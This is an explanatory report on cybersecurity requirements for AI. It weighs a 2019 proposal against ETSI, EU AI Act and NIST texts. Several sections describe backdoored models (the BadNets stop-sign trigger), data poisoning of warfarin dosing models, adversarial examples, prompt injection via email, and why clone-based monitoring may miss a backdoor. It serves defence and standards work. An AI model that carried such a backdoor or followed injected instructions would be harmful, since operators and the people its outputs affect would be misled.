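# Cybersecurity requirements for trustworthy AI: supply chain, adversarial robustness and monitoring

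## The attacks on AI systems and the three proposed requirements

Cybersecurity for artificial intelligence protects AI systems from people who want to steal them, disable them or change how they behave. Part of it is ordinary computer security, since AI runs on ordinary computers. The rest is needed because most AI systems now learn from data. Someone who can add records to that data, or choose the finished system's input, may change its behaviour without breaking into anything.

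In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi proposed three requirements for AI systems that do security work. Suppliers should develop the systems in house, train them against inputs crafted to mislead them, and monitor them around the clock by comparing them with a copy of the same system. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Tom McCutcheon at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratories. Their four-page opinion piece contains no experiments and relies on other people's demonstrations of what attackers can do.

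### How a model learns, and where attackers can reach it

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest kind, linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x + b. Here x holds the facts about one case (such as a patient's age, genes and other medicines), w holds a weight for each fact, and b is a constant. Training searches for the values of w and b that bring the predictions closest to known answers, usually by minimizing the average squared error, (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², over the n training cases, where yᵢ is the known answer for case i. Developers then check the model on cases they held back. If it does well enough, an operator deploys it, or puts it to use on new cases.

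Neural networks follow the same principle with far more weights, arranged in layers, and nobody can tell what such a network will do by reading its weights. Training one takes a lot of computing. Many users therefore send the job to a cloud provider or start from a model that someone else has trained, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) observed in *BadNets*. A system's supply chain is everything that comes from outside, including data, pretrained models, software packages, cloud services and hardware.

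Attackers can add harmful examples to an AI system's training data, which is called data poisoning. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) tested this attack on a public dataset of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies considerably from person to person. The attack adds fake patient records to the training data. A program then retrains the model, measures its error, adjusts the fake records to increase that error, and repeats the process. When fake records made up 8% of the training data, the predicted dose changed by 75.06% for half the patients. At 20%, the corresponding change for one type of regression was 139.31%.

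Taddeo and colleagues cite the 8% result and describe the patients as "relying on the system for their treatment", but the experiment used stored records, and no patient took a dose the model had chosen. The article also leaves out TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues published alongside the attack. The 75.06% figure is for a regression model without a defence. TRIM fits the model, sets aside the records that fit worst, and fits it again, repeating until the selection of records stops changing. In most of their experiments, it kept the error within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data.

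Still, the attacker may need much less than 8%. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) again used warfarin data, this time pooled from 59 contributors who each supplied 1.7% on average. Adding 2% of poisoned data raised the models' typical error by 29%. One dishonest contributor of about average size could have supplied that much. The attacker doesn't need to see the real training data either. Jagielski and colleagues crafted poisoned data using a substitute dataset and found that in most cases it did comparable damage to the real target.

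Some poisoning plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues built a classifier for US street signs that recognised stop signs correctly unless they carried a special sticker, in which case it classified them as speed limit signs. A customer who had outsourced the training would have found nothing wrong, because such a model performs as well as the best available on the customer's own test images. The backdoor could also survive retraining for a different task, where the trigger cut accuracy by 25% on average. Taddeo and colleagues also use the stop sign example and warn of autonomous vehicles speeding through crossroads, though the demonstration involved only an image classifier and no vehicle. They credit the example to a different study, by Eykholt and colleagues, but the set-up they describe, with stickered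 signs mislabelled in the training set, is the one in *BadNets*.

Other attackers alter the model's input rather than the model itself. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Changes to an image that a person would not notice can be enough. The 2019 article mentions a 3D-printed turtle that an image-recognition system classified as a rifle, and specially made spectacles that caused such a system to misidentify the people wearing them. The article describes the turtle as manipulation of a network's "categorization models", which is confusing because the attack did not change the model. The distinction matters to defenders because securing the training data does not stop attacks like the turtle.

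Prompt injection is the version of this that applies to language models. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will process. For example, if a company uses a model to sort incoming email, a stranger could send a message telling it to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The model receives both the operator's instructions and the stranger's message as text, with no reliable boundary between them, so it may follow the stranger's instructions. The attacker needs a way to get text to the model, but no mathematics or access to the weights. The harm depends on what the operator has allowed the system to do. The 2019 article, which appeared before chatbots came into general use, does not discuss this attack.

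Attackers may also want to steal a model or information about its training data. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways to do this. An outsider who can send a model enough well-chosen queries may be able to rebuild it, or to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Someone with access to the hardware can try to recover the weights from the chip's power consumption. Four bits of a weight have only sixteen possible values, so the attacker calculates the expected power consumption for each, feeds in known inputs, measures the real consumption, and keeps the value that matches best. The owner of a stolen model loses property and secrets, and the attacker can use the copy to refine adversarial examples in private before using them on the original.

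### The argument against trust

Taddeo and colleagues focus on AI that defends other systems. This includes software that tests and repairs itself, systems that respond to attacks on their own (by laying decoys, for instance), and systems that detect threats and anomalies. Earlier cyberattacks mostly stole data or caused damage, but an attack on one of these AI systems can take control of it while it keeps running. For example, an attacker with a backdoor into an anomaly detector can stop it from raising an alarm about a particular intrusion.

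The article's examples involve drug doses, road signs, a turtle and spectacles, and none comes from a system of that sort. The extrapolation is still fair, because Jagielski and colleagues list earlier demonstrations of poisoning against spam filters, malware classifiers and programs that detect denial-of-service attacks.

The argument begins with the difficulty of detecting attacks. Nobody can fully explain why a neural network produced a given output, so it is hard to tell an attack from an ordinary error. A system with a backdoor behaves as expected until it receives the trigger, and even then a skilled attacker may need it to deviate only slightly. In the paper's hypothetical example, an intruder wearing spectacles that fool the camera controlling a door might get in without leaving any sign of a breach.

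Defenders cannot count on seeing an attack when it happens, and it is often infeasible to establish beforehand that the system would withstand one, because that would mean trying every possible disturbance of every input. If each pixel in a single greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels can become one shade lighter, become one shade darker or stay the same, there are already 3^784 versions, or roughly 10^374. Taddeo and colleagues call the assessment of robustness "often a computationally intractable problem" and conclude that tests during design and development provide little, if any, information about how robust a system will be in use.

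The remaining basis for trusting a system is its record, which is how people commonly decide whom to trust. The article defines trustworthiness as a prediction, based on past behaviour, of how likely the other party is to behave as expected, together with a measure of the risk if it does not. This prediction fails for AI because a year of good behaviour does not show how a system will respond to an attack it has never faced, and a system with a dormant backdoor would have behaved just as well that year. The authors hold that trust is unjustified when nobody can estimate the probability that a system will behave as expected.

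They still accept delegating security tasks to AI, but on the basis of reliance, not trust. By their definitions, trust means delegating a task with little or no control over how the other party performs it, while reliance means delegating with some form of control, including above all the power to stop. They want standards bodies to aim for "reliable AI" instead of trustworthy AI.

The point about backdoors is the strongest, because the backdoored networks in *BadNets* were built to pass the customer's tests and would have passed them. The point about testing is weaker. Nobody can try every input, but some guarantees cover untested inputs too. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, for plain linear regression with up to a fifth of the data poisoned, a model trained with TRIM should have at most about 1.25 times the error of the best clean model, whatever the poisoned records contain. The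 proof assumes that the algorithm finds the best solution, which it may not, and a linear model is far easier to reason about than a large neural network. The difficulty is therefore real for the systems most people now use, but it is a matter of degree, and a standard could reasonably require a proof where one is available.

### The three requirements

The article calls the first requirement in-house development. Standards for AI that protects critical national infrastructure should ensure "that reliable suppliers design and develop their models in house". The suppliers should also collect, curate and validate the training and testing data themselves, and keep it secure. A water company could still buy its anomaly detector, provided that the firm selling it had built it. The authors worry about commercial services for development and training, because a breach of a cloud provider could expose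 both the model and its data. In-house development is therefore meant to protect against poisoning, theft and backdoors inserted by an outside trainer. The authors claim only that it would rule out many attacks that come over internet connections, and a disloyal employee would remain a risk. The warfarin data also suggest a drawback, since a developer who accepts no outside records avoids the one dishonest contributor but loses the records of the other 58.

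Adversarial training, the second requirement, uses one AI system to attack another so that developers can find the target's weak points and strengthen it. It addresses attacks like the turtle and the spectacles. Taddeo and colleagues note that the benefit depends on how refined the attacking model is, so they ask standards bodies to make the training mandatory and set "appropriate levels of refinement", but they do not say what those levels would be. They also say developers should build the models in house and for the specific task. The method is less effective against backdoors, because a generated attack would have to happen to include a trigger that the developers do not know exists.

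The third requirement is "parallel and dynamic monitoring", which is continuous. The provider keeps a clone of the system under controlled conditions, regularly subjects it to simulated attacks, and uses its behaviour as the baseline for the deployed system. Divergence beyond a threshold triggers an alert. The provider sets the threshold case by case according to the risk, and the authors think even zero might be workable for a system that meets the other two requirements. Monitoring is meant to catch whatever got past the earlier measures, which fits awkwardly with the authors' preceding point that a skilful attack may cause a divergence too small to notice. A clone of a model with a backdoor also has the backdoor, so comparing the two may not reveal it.

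The requirements apply only to AI that performs cybersecurity tasks. Systems for national security and defence should meet them in full, and the authors call them "essential preconditions" for systems that protect critical national infrastructure. The cost may be too high for the average commercial product, and small and medium-sized firms may adopt the requirements in part, depending on their business and what they are protecting. The article does not estimate that cost or say which part a small firm should adopt first.

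### How much of the dispute is about words

Taddeo and colleagues warn against standards that seek to elicit trust "and thus forgo monitoring and control of AI". In its press release for the article, *New approach needed for defining AI standards in cybersecurity, say Oxford academics* (2019), the Oxford Internet Institute went further, claiming that current trust-based standards typically involve little or no control over how AI performs its tasks. Yet one of the documents that the article names as trust-centred is *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had presented seven months earlier. The guidelines' seven requirements include human oversight, a fallback plan, traceability and auditability, so an operator who followed them would not be forgoing control.

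Standards bodies have since settled on a similar meaning. *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines the word as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Verification involves checking, so trustworthy AI in this sense is more or less what Taddeo and colleagues call reliable AI.

Philosophers do not agree on the terms either. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of reliance from Sanford Goldberg, for whom relying on a thing means acting on the supposition that it will do what it is supposed to do. People rely on seat belts in this sense without supervising them, so the 2019 article adds control to reliance. Zanotti and colleagues also describe the account closest to that article's, by Ferrario and colleagues. In it, a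 doctor who uses a medical AI system and keeps checking its performance merely relies on it, and once she stops checking, she trusts it. The more common view, according to the survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), is that trust is reliance plus some "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. On that view, a person could stop monitoring a machine altogether and still not trust it, just as people use a lamp without trusting it.

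Other critics of the phrase "trustworthy AI" agree only partly with the 2019 article by Taddeo and colleagues. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's expert group, dismissed the phrase as "conceptual nonsense". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, sets out that charge along with Mark Ryan's proposal to speak of "Reliable AI". Ryan argues that a machine has no goodwill and cannot bear moral responsibility, and no test result could change that. The objection of Taddeo and colleagues is about evidence, so it would no longer apply if engineers learned to prove that a model contained no backdoor and to bound its behaviour under attack. Ryan's objection would still apply. For anyone who has to secure a system, the argument from evidence is more useful because it concerns things that one could measure.

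The word "trustworthy" is still applied to AI despite criticism, as Freiman predicted. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) accept that the terminology is now established. Writing about the EU's AI Act, they suggest treating trustworthiness as a property of a whole network of relations, in which people still play a fundamental part, rather than of the artefact alone.

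Two points remain apart from the choice of words. The first is that a label that invites trust may lead people to lower their guard. Pupillo and colleagues point to drivers who had accidents because they followed their satellite navigation without question. That anecdote illustrates over-reliance, but it doesn't show that a different label would have helped.

"Oversight" can mean a person who is able to step in, or a yearly audit, whereas the 2019 proposal calls for continuous, measured comparison. The proposal also calls for developers to avoid outside models and rented computers, which none of the expert group's seven requirements does. A security team could accept or reject these substantive demands without taking a view on whether machines deserve trust.

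### The CEPS task force and other responses

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels, started a task force on AI and cybersecurity in the autumn of 2019. Its members included seventeen private organisations and eight EU institutions. In the final report, Pupillo and colleagues recommend that standards and certification for AI in cybersecurity focus on "the reliability of AI, rather than its trustworthiness", and they list in-house development, adversarial training and monitoring against a clone as the way to achieve this. The report's adoption of these requirements is hardly independent confirmation of them, because Taddeo sat on the task force's advisory board and wrote the section on trustworthy versus reliable AI, and the policy chapter takes its account of the requirements from the 2019 article.

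The task force changed the monitoring requirement to "parallel and dynamic monitoring or punctual checks", the last phrase presumably meaning checks at particular moments. The policy chapter puts this alternative in its heading, then quotes the original demand for monitoring "twenty-four hours a day, seven days a week" without explaining how the two fit together. A firm that compared its system with a clone once a month could say that it followed the CEPS recommendation, but it would fail the 2019 requirement. The chapter's summary also drops the divergence threshold and no longer addresses how much difference should count as an alarm. It calls for metrics of refinement for adversarial training, as the original did, but offers none.

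In the book chapter *On the Risks of Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Taddeo again considers when trust in AI for security tasks is justified and what measures would let people rely on it when trust is not justified. There appears to be no published rebuttal of the three requirements. Critics have focused on the word "trustworthy" and written little about clones or in-house data.

CEPS's *Artificial Intelligence and cybersecurity* (2021), a commentary by the task force's four rapporteurs, begins to take a different approach to the supply chain. It repeats the call for in-house development but also asks developers to keep secure logs of who changed the code, when and why, and to hold "cyber-secure pedigrees" for the software libraries and training data they use. A pedigree is only useful for something that came from elsewhere, so the advice assumes that developers will keep using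 outside parts and asks them to know the history of those parts. The commentary appeared on 21 April 2021, the day the European Commission proposed its AI Act. The rapporteurs welcomed the proposal's requirements for high-risk systems, which covered data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and security, but complained that the draft could have been clearer about the steps needed to secure those systems.

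## Finding out which requirements apply

As of December 2026, the European standards body ETSI has published a baseline security standard for AI, and the US standards agency NIST is drafting guidance. The EU's AI Act is in force, but its main security duties have not yet started. Much of this material will not apply to any given system. To find out which requirements do, an organisation needs to establish its role, the system's legal class, the assets it has to protect and the attacks it expects.

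Suppose a water company buys software that detects intruders on the network controlling its pumps. The supplier took a pretrained model from a third firm and trained it further on network traffic.

### Role, legal class, assets and threat model

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard that assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators deploy or maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. Here the supplier is a developer, and the water company is an operator as well as the custodian of any network records it hands over. If the company's engineers later retrain the model on new traffic, the company also takes on a developer's duties, because retraining adapts the model.

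The main roles under the AI Act are provider and deployer. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An operator that changes a system can become its provider. Under the AI Act as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one. The water company should therefore read the supplier's terms on modification before it signs.

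A system's legal class depends mostly on its purpose. The AI Act places most of its security duties on high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and the safety of critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A program that recommended warfarin doses to doctors would normally qualify because it is a medical device.

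The water company's pressure monitor would be high-risk, but its intrusion detector probably would not. Recital 55 of the Act gives systems that monitor water pressure as examples of safety components in critical infrastructure, and it excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. However, a recital only guides interpretation, and the 2026 amendments added a paragraph to Article 6 under which AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. The company would therefore need a lawyer's opinion on a detector that could shut down pumps on its own.

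The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi wanted those systems to meet their three requirements in full. The security software they had in mind for critical infrastructure also mostly falls outside the high-risk class, so the Act imposes few security duties on the systems their 2019 proposal was written for. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may fill part of the gap. It covers hardware and software supplied on the EU market, whether or not it contains AI, and lists intrusion detection systems among the "important products" that need closer checks. It would bind a detector's supplier, but not a water company that built one purely for its own use.

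Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many uses, have a separate duty to secure any model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. That duty applies from 2 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The duty may cover the firm that made the original pretrained model in the example, but not the water company.

The next step is an inventory of assets, which ETSI requires from developers, operators and custodians. It must show how the assets depend on each other. For the detector, it would include the traffic records, the labels marking past intrusions, the weights, the settings that determine when an alert goes out, and the channel through which the supplier sends updates. The update channel is easy to forget, but it belongs in the inventory because anyone who controls it can replace the model.

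The threat model describes what an attacker knows, can change and wants. For the detector, one entry might be an intruder who has read the supplier's public documentation, can send traffic over the network, and wants to go unnoticed. Another might be a dishonest employee at the firm that made the original model, who can alter the training data but knows nothing about the water company. The first threat calls for tests with disguised traffic, and the second for checks on where the model came from. ETSI's standard requires an organisation to analyse threats and manage the risks, and to repeat this whenever it adds or changes a setting. Developers must tell the operator about any threat they find but cannot resolve, so the water company should ask for a list of these.

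With these answers, the company can list its requirements, starting with those in law, then those in its contracts, then those in standards it has chosen to follow. It should note who has to act on each one. The supplier has to do some of the work on the detector, and the company can only ensure this happens by writing it into the contract.

### The thirteen principles in ETSI's standard

EN 304 223 began as a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April and a European standard in December. The standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption does not make the standard law, so an organisation follows it by choice or because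 a customer insists.

It covers AI systems in general, including generative AI, but not those that academics build only for research and never deploy. Its thirteen principles span a system's life from design to disposal.

| Phase | Principle | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats and risks | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function and performance | Developers, operators |
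| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
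| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support end-users and affected entities | Mostly operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, operators |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models securely | Developers, operators |

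Buying a system removes few of these duties. As an operator, the water company would still have to test the detector with the supplier's help before deploying it, explain its limitations to the staff who use it, keep incident and recovery plans, and securely delete the data and configuration details when it retires the system.

Each principle contains numbered provisions, and the verb in a provision determines its force. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation, which it may decline. Some provisions contain both. For example, an organisation that works with an external provider shall carry out a due diligence assessment and should ensure that the provider follows the standard. A buyer who reads only the headings could easily overestimate what a conforming supplier has done, because most of the provisions under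 a heading such as "Monitor the system's behaviour" are optional.

### How the standard compares with the 2019 proposal

Taddeo and colleagues wanted suppliers to build their own models and collect their own data. The ETSI standard allows external components under certain conditions. Anyone who uses one must assess its AI-specific risks and carry out due diligence. An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing (for example, because there is no other supplier), add controls to reduce the risk, and share the documentation with end-users. Developers and operators must also re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use.

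All six supply-chain provisions use "shall", so this is one of the firmest parts of the ETSI standard, but it offers a different kind of protection from training a model in-house. A developer that trained its own model on its own data would never have received the backdoored street-sign classifier that Gu and colleagues built. A buyer who re-ran the published evaluations on that classifier would have seen good results, though due diligence could still have helped if it revealed that nobody could account for how the model had been trained. The advantage of ETSI's approach is that ordinary firms can follow it, even if they can't afford to train a large model.

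The standard requires developers and operators to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It does not prescribe adversarial training or any other method, so they can use methods that suit the system better, such as limiting what a language model may do after reading a stranger's email. But the standard gives no measure for "withstand", and no neural network would comply if the word were taken literally. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Compliance can be checked only once the threat model specifies the attacks and someone sets a pass mark for the tests. The 2019 article left the same gap in its requirement for adversarial training.

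The standard requires the least in monitoring. The only mandatory provision under Principle 12 is that operators shall log system and user actions, so an operator who never reads the logs could still meet it. Analysing the logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour, tracking performance over time and watching the model's internal states are only recommended. The standard also specifies no reference copy or divergence threshold. The nearest equivalent is a recommendation that operators be able to restore a "known good state" after an attack, which would help with recovery but not detection.

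Investigators need logs to work out afterwards what happened, but the 2019 proposal depends on monitoring to catch whatever got past the earlier measures. An organisation that wants that protection will have to treat the recommendations under Principle 12 as requirements and say so in its contracts.

The standard also covers topics that the 2019 article left out. Its introduction lists, among the risks particular to AI, indirect prompt injection, an attack through documents or web pages that the system reads. One provision requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. For a system that reads outside text, that provision may help more than the general duty to withstand attacks, because it limits the damage when an injection succeeds.

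### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life cycle. Its fifth paragraph deals with attackers. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, and the technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five kinds of problem:

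- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pretrained components;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks, such as stealing the model or extracting its training data;
- model flaws.

The verbs describe different stages of dealing with an attack. Suppose a high-risk system, such as the water company's pressure monitor, is built on a model that might contain a backdoor. To prevent the attack, the provider could check the model's provenance before using it. To detect it, the provider could feed the monitor staged pressure failures and see whether it missed any. Once there was good reason to suspect a backdoor, the company could respond by switching to a simple pressure alarm, and the provider could resolve the problem by retraining from a different model. A permanent second alarm, independent of the AI, would control the consequences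 if all these measures failed.

The 2019 proposal does not cover all of these verbs. In-house development and adversarial training are ways to prevent attacks, and monitoring detects them. Taddeo and colleagues also insist on keeping the power to stop a system, which is a form of response, but none of their three requirements covers how to repair an AI system after an attack or contain the harm in the meantime. Article 15 is broader but names no technique, and "where appropriate" lets a provider argue that some measures do not suit its system.

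Other articles of the Act cover the supply chain and monitoring. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026, the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The amendments also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Like ETSI's standard, the Act allows third-party components and regulates the relationship with their suppliers.

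The Act is stricter on monitoring than the standard. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how a system operates and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The water company would therefore be legally required to watch its pressure monitor, whereas the ETSI standard would only recommend that it analyse its intrusion detector's logs. Neither text requires comparison with a reference copy.

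### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Union published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. According to the recitals, the duties were postponed because the standards and the national supervisory authorities were not ready in time.

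A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. A private buyer in 2028 may therefore unknowingly buy a 2027 design that nobody has had to assess against Article 15. The buyer can ask when the provider first marketed the model and whether it meets Article 15 despite the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

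Most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to AI in machinery, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where other product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. Anyone with AI inside a regulated product should check again after the August 2027 deadline to see which requirements apply.

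The Omnibus also added to the AI Act a link to the Cyber Resilience Act that already existed in the latter. Under the European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), a provision of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act's Article 15 if both the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The manufacturer must still show in its EU declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires, so it cannot ignore data poisoning just because its software has no conventional vulnerabilities. The requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply in full.

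The new clause in the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Manufacturers have little use for it yet, because Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act (*Art. 12 CRA*) applies only from 11 December 2027, nine days after the Annex III duties begin. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes medical devices, so the maker of a warfarin program would have to meet Article 15 of the AI Act directly.

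### The draft standard behind Article 15

A provider can try to prove compliance with Article 15 from the text alone, but most will want a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the law. ETSI's standard does not have this status. The candidate is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, which two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing at the Commission's request.

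The draft starts with much the same procedure as the one above. The provider describes the system's circumstances and assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks are relevant. Clause 10 then applies the five verbs (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control) to each of the five problems in Article 15. Each combination has its own subclause, twenty-five in all, and a further subclause covers threats to generative AI. Clause 11 covers testing, including what the tester should assume the attacker knows and what result counts as acceptable. Clause 12 sets out the documentation, from the threats and risks to the instructions for use.

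The definitions give some idea of what CEN-CENELEC mean by the verbs. Detection relies on monitoring, on analysis of behaviour or data, or on "deviations from expected operation", and can happen during training as well as in use. Such deviations include the divergence that the 2019 proposal was meant to measure, so comparison with a reference copy would be one way to detect an attack, though the definition does not require it. Control means limiting or containing the consequences of an attack over time so that the system can keep running within acceptable risk.

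Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft's introduction states that no set of measures removes every risk. Ordinary IT security is outside the draft's scope, so a provider could apply every measure in the grid and still have an insecure system if the server holding the weights were unprotected.

On 7 May 2026, CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft to their members for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies vote and comment. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), from Denmark's national body, Danish Standards, gives 30 July as the end of the consultation. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, so providers are still working from a draft in December 2026. The date could slip, since the draft reached the enquiry stage more than eight months late. After publication, the Commission must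 still assess the standard and cite it before the presumption applies.

A provider with a December 2027 deadline cannot sensibly wait for all that. The grid comes directly from Article 15, which is already law, so a provider that fills it in now will have most of the necessary evidence even if the wording of individual measures changes. Danish Standards listed companion drafts on risk management and logging that were also in consultation that summer, and providers will need to read the finished cybersecurity standard alongside them.

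### What NIST offers in the United States

The nearest American counterpart to ETSI's standard is a NIST draft from December 2025, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft, also called IR 8596 or the Cyber AI Profile, presents NIST's plan for applying its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It arranges its guidance under the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These overlap with the verbs of Article 15, so an organisation active in both the US and the EU could keep one set of records for both.

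The profile has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The part on cyber defence is closer to the original subject of the 2019 article than anything else in these documents, since it covers both the difficulties and the opportunities of relying on AI for defence.

NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. The overlays should be more concrete than the profile because they select and adjust individual controls. The water company's detector would come under predictive AI.

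Both projects changed their names in autumn 2026 because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The COSAiS overlays became COSIS, and the Cyber AI Profile became the Cyber SI Profile. The scope did not change, and guidance with "Super Intelligence" in the title also covers ordinary predictive models. Documents issued before the order keep their old names.

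Neither project is finished. Comments on the profile closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST had planned to release a fuller public draft during the year. It held three working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The most recent text on the overlays is NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), issued in January to gather views before a first public draft. An organisation can use these texts to check its own list for omissions, but it would be unwise to write them into a contract yet.

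NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary guidance, and NIST describes its overlays as suggestions from which organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" as apply to them. Federal agencies, however, must apply SP 800-53 to their own systems under other rules. An executive order of June 2026 did not change this for private firms. In *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the order's framework for developers of advanced AI as voluntary, and finds that the administration prefers to act through areas such as procurement and national security. For an American supplier, binding requirements are therefore more likely to come from a government contract or a European customer than from NIST.

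### From each risk to the evidence

The table below combines the European requirements with those of 2019. The AI Act column applies only to high-risk systems, and only from the dates given above. The last column lists records that would let an outsider check whether an organisation had done the work. This list is a practical interpretation of the texts, and none of them prescribes it.

| Risk | 2019 requirement | EN 304 223 provision | AI Act duty | Evidence to expect |
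|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pretrained model contains a backdoor | Develop the model in house | Shall assess external components (5.1.2-4), justify poorly documented ones (5.2.3-2) and re-run evaluations (5.2.3-3) | Measures against model poisoning (Art. 15); written agreement with suppliers (Art. 25) | Supplier assessment, signed agreement, the organisation's own evaluation results |
| Someone poisons the training data | Collect, curate and validate data in house | Shall check and clean data (5.2.1-4.1) and document where public data came from (5.2.4-2) | Data quality (Art. 10); measures against data poisoning (Art. 15) | Source and date of each dataset, results of data checks |
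| Adversarial examples mislead the model | Adversarial training | Shall design systems to withstand attacks (5.1.2-2) and test before release (5.2.5-1) | Measures against adversarial examples (Art. 15) | Threat model, attack tests and the pass mark set for them |
| Prompt injection turns the system against its operator | None | Shall grant only the permissions the system needs (5.1.2-6) | Resistance to attempts to alter use or outputs (Art. 15) | List of permissions with reasons, injection tests |
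| An outsider steals the model or its data | Develop in house and keep data secure | Shall control access (5.2.2-1) and limit attacks through interfaces offered to customers (5.2.2-2) | Measures against confidentiality attacks (Art. 15) | Access records, query limits, extraction tests |
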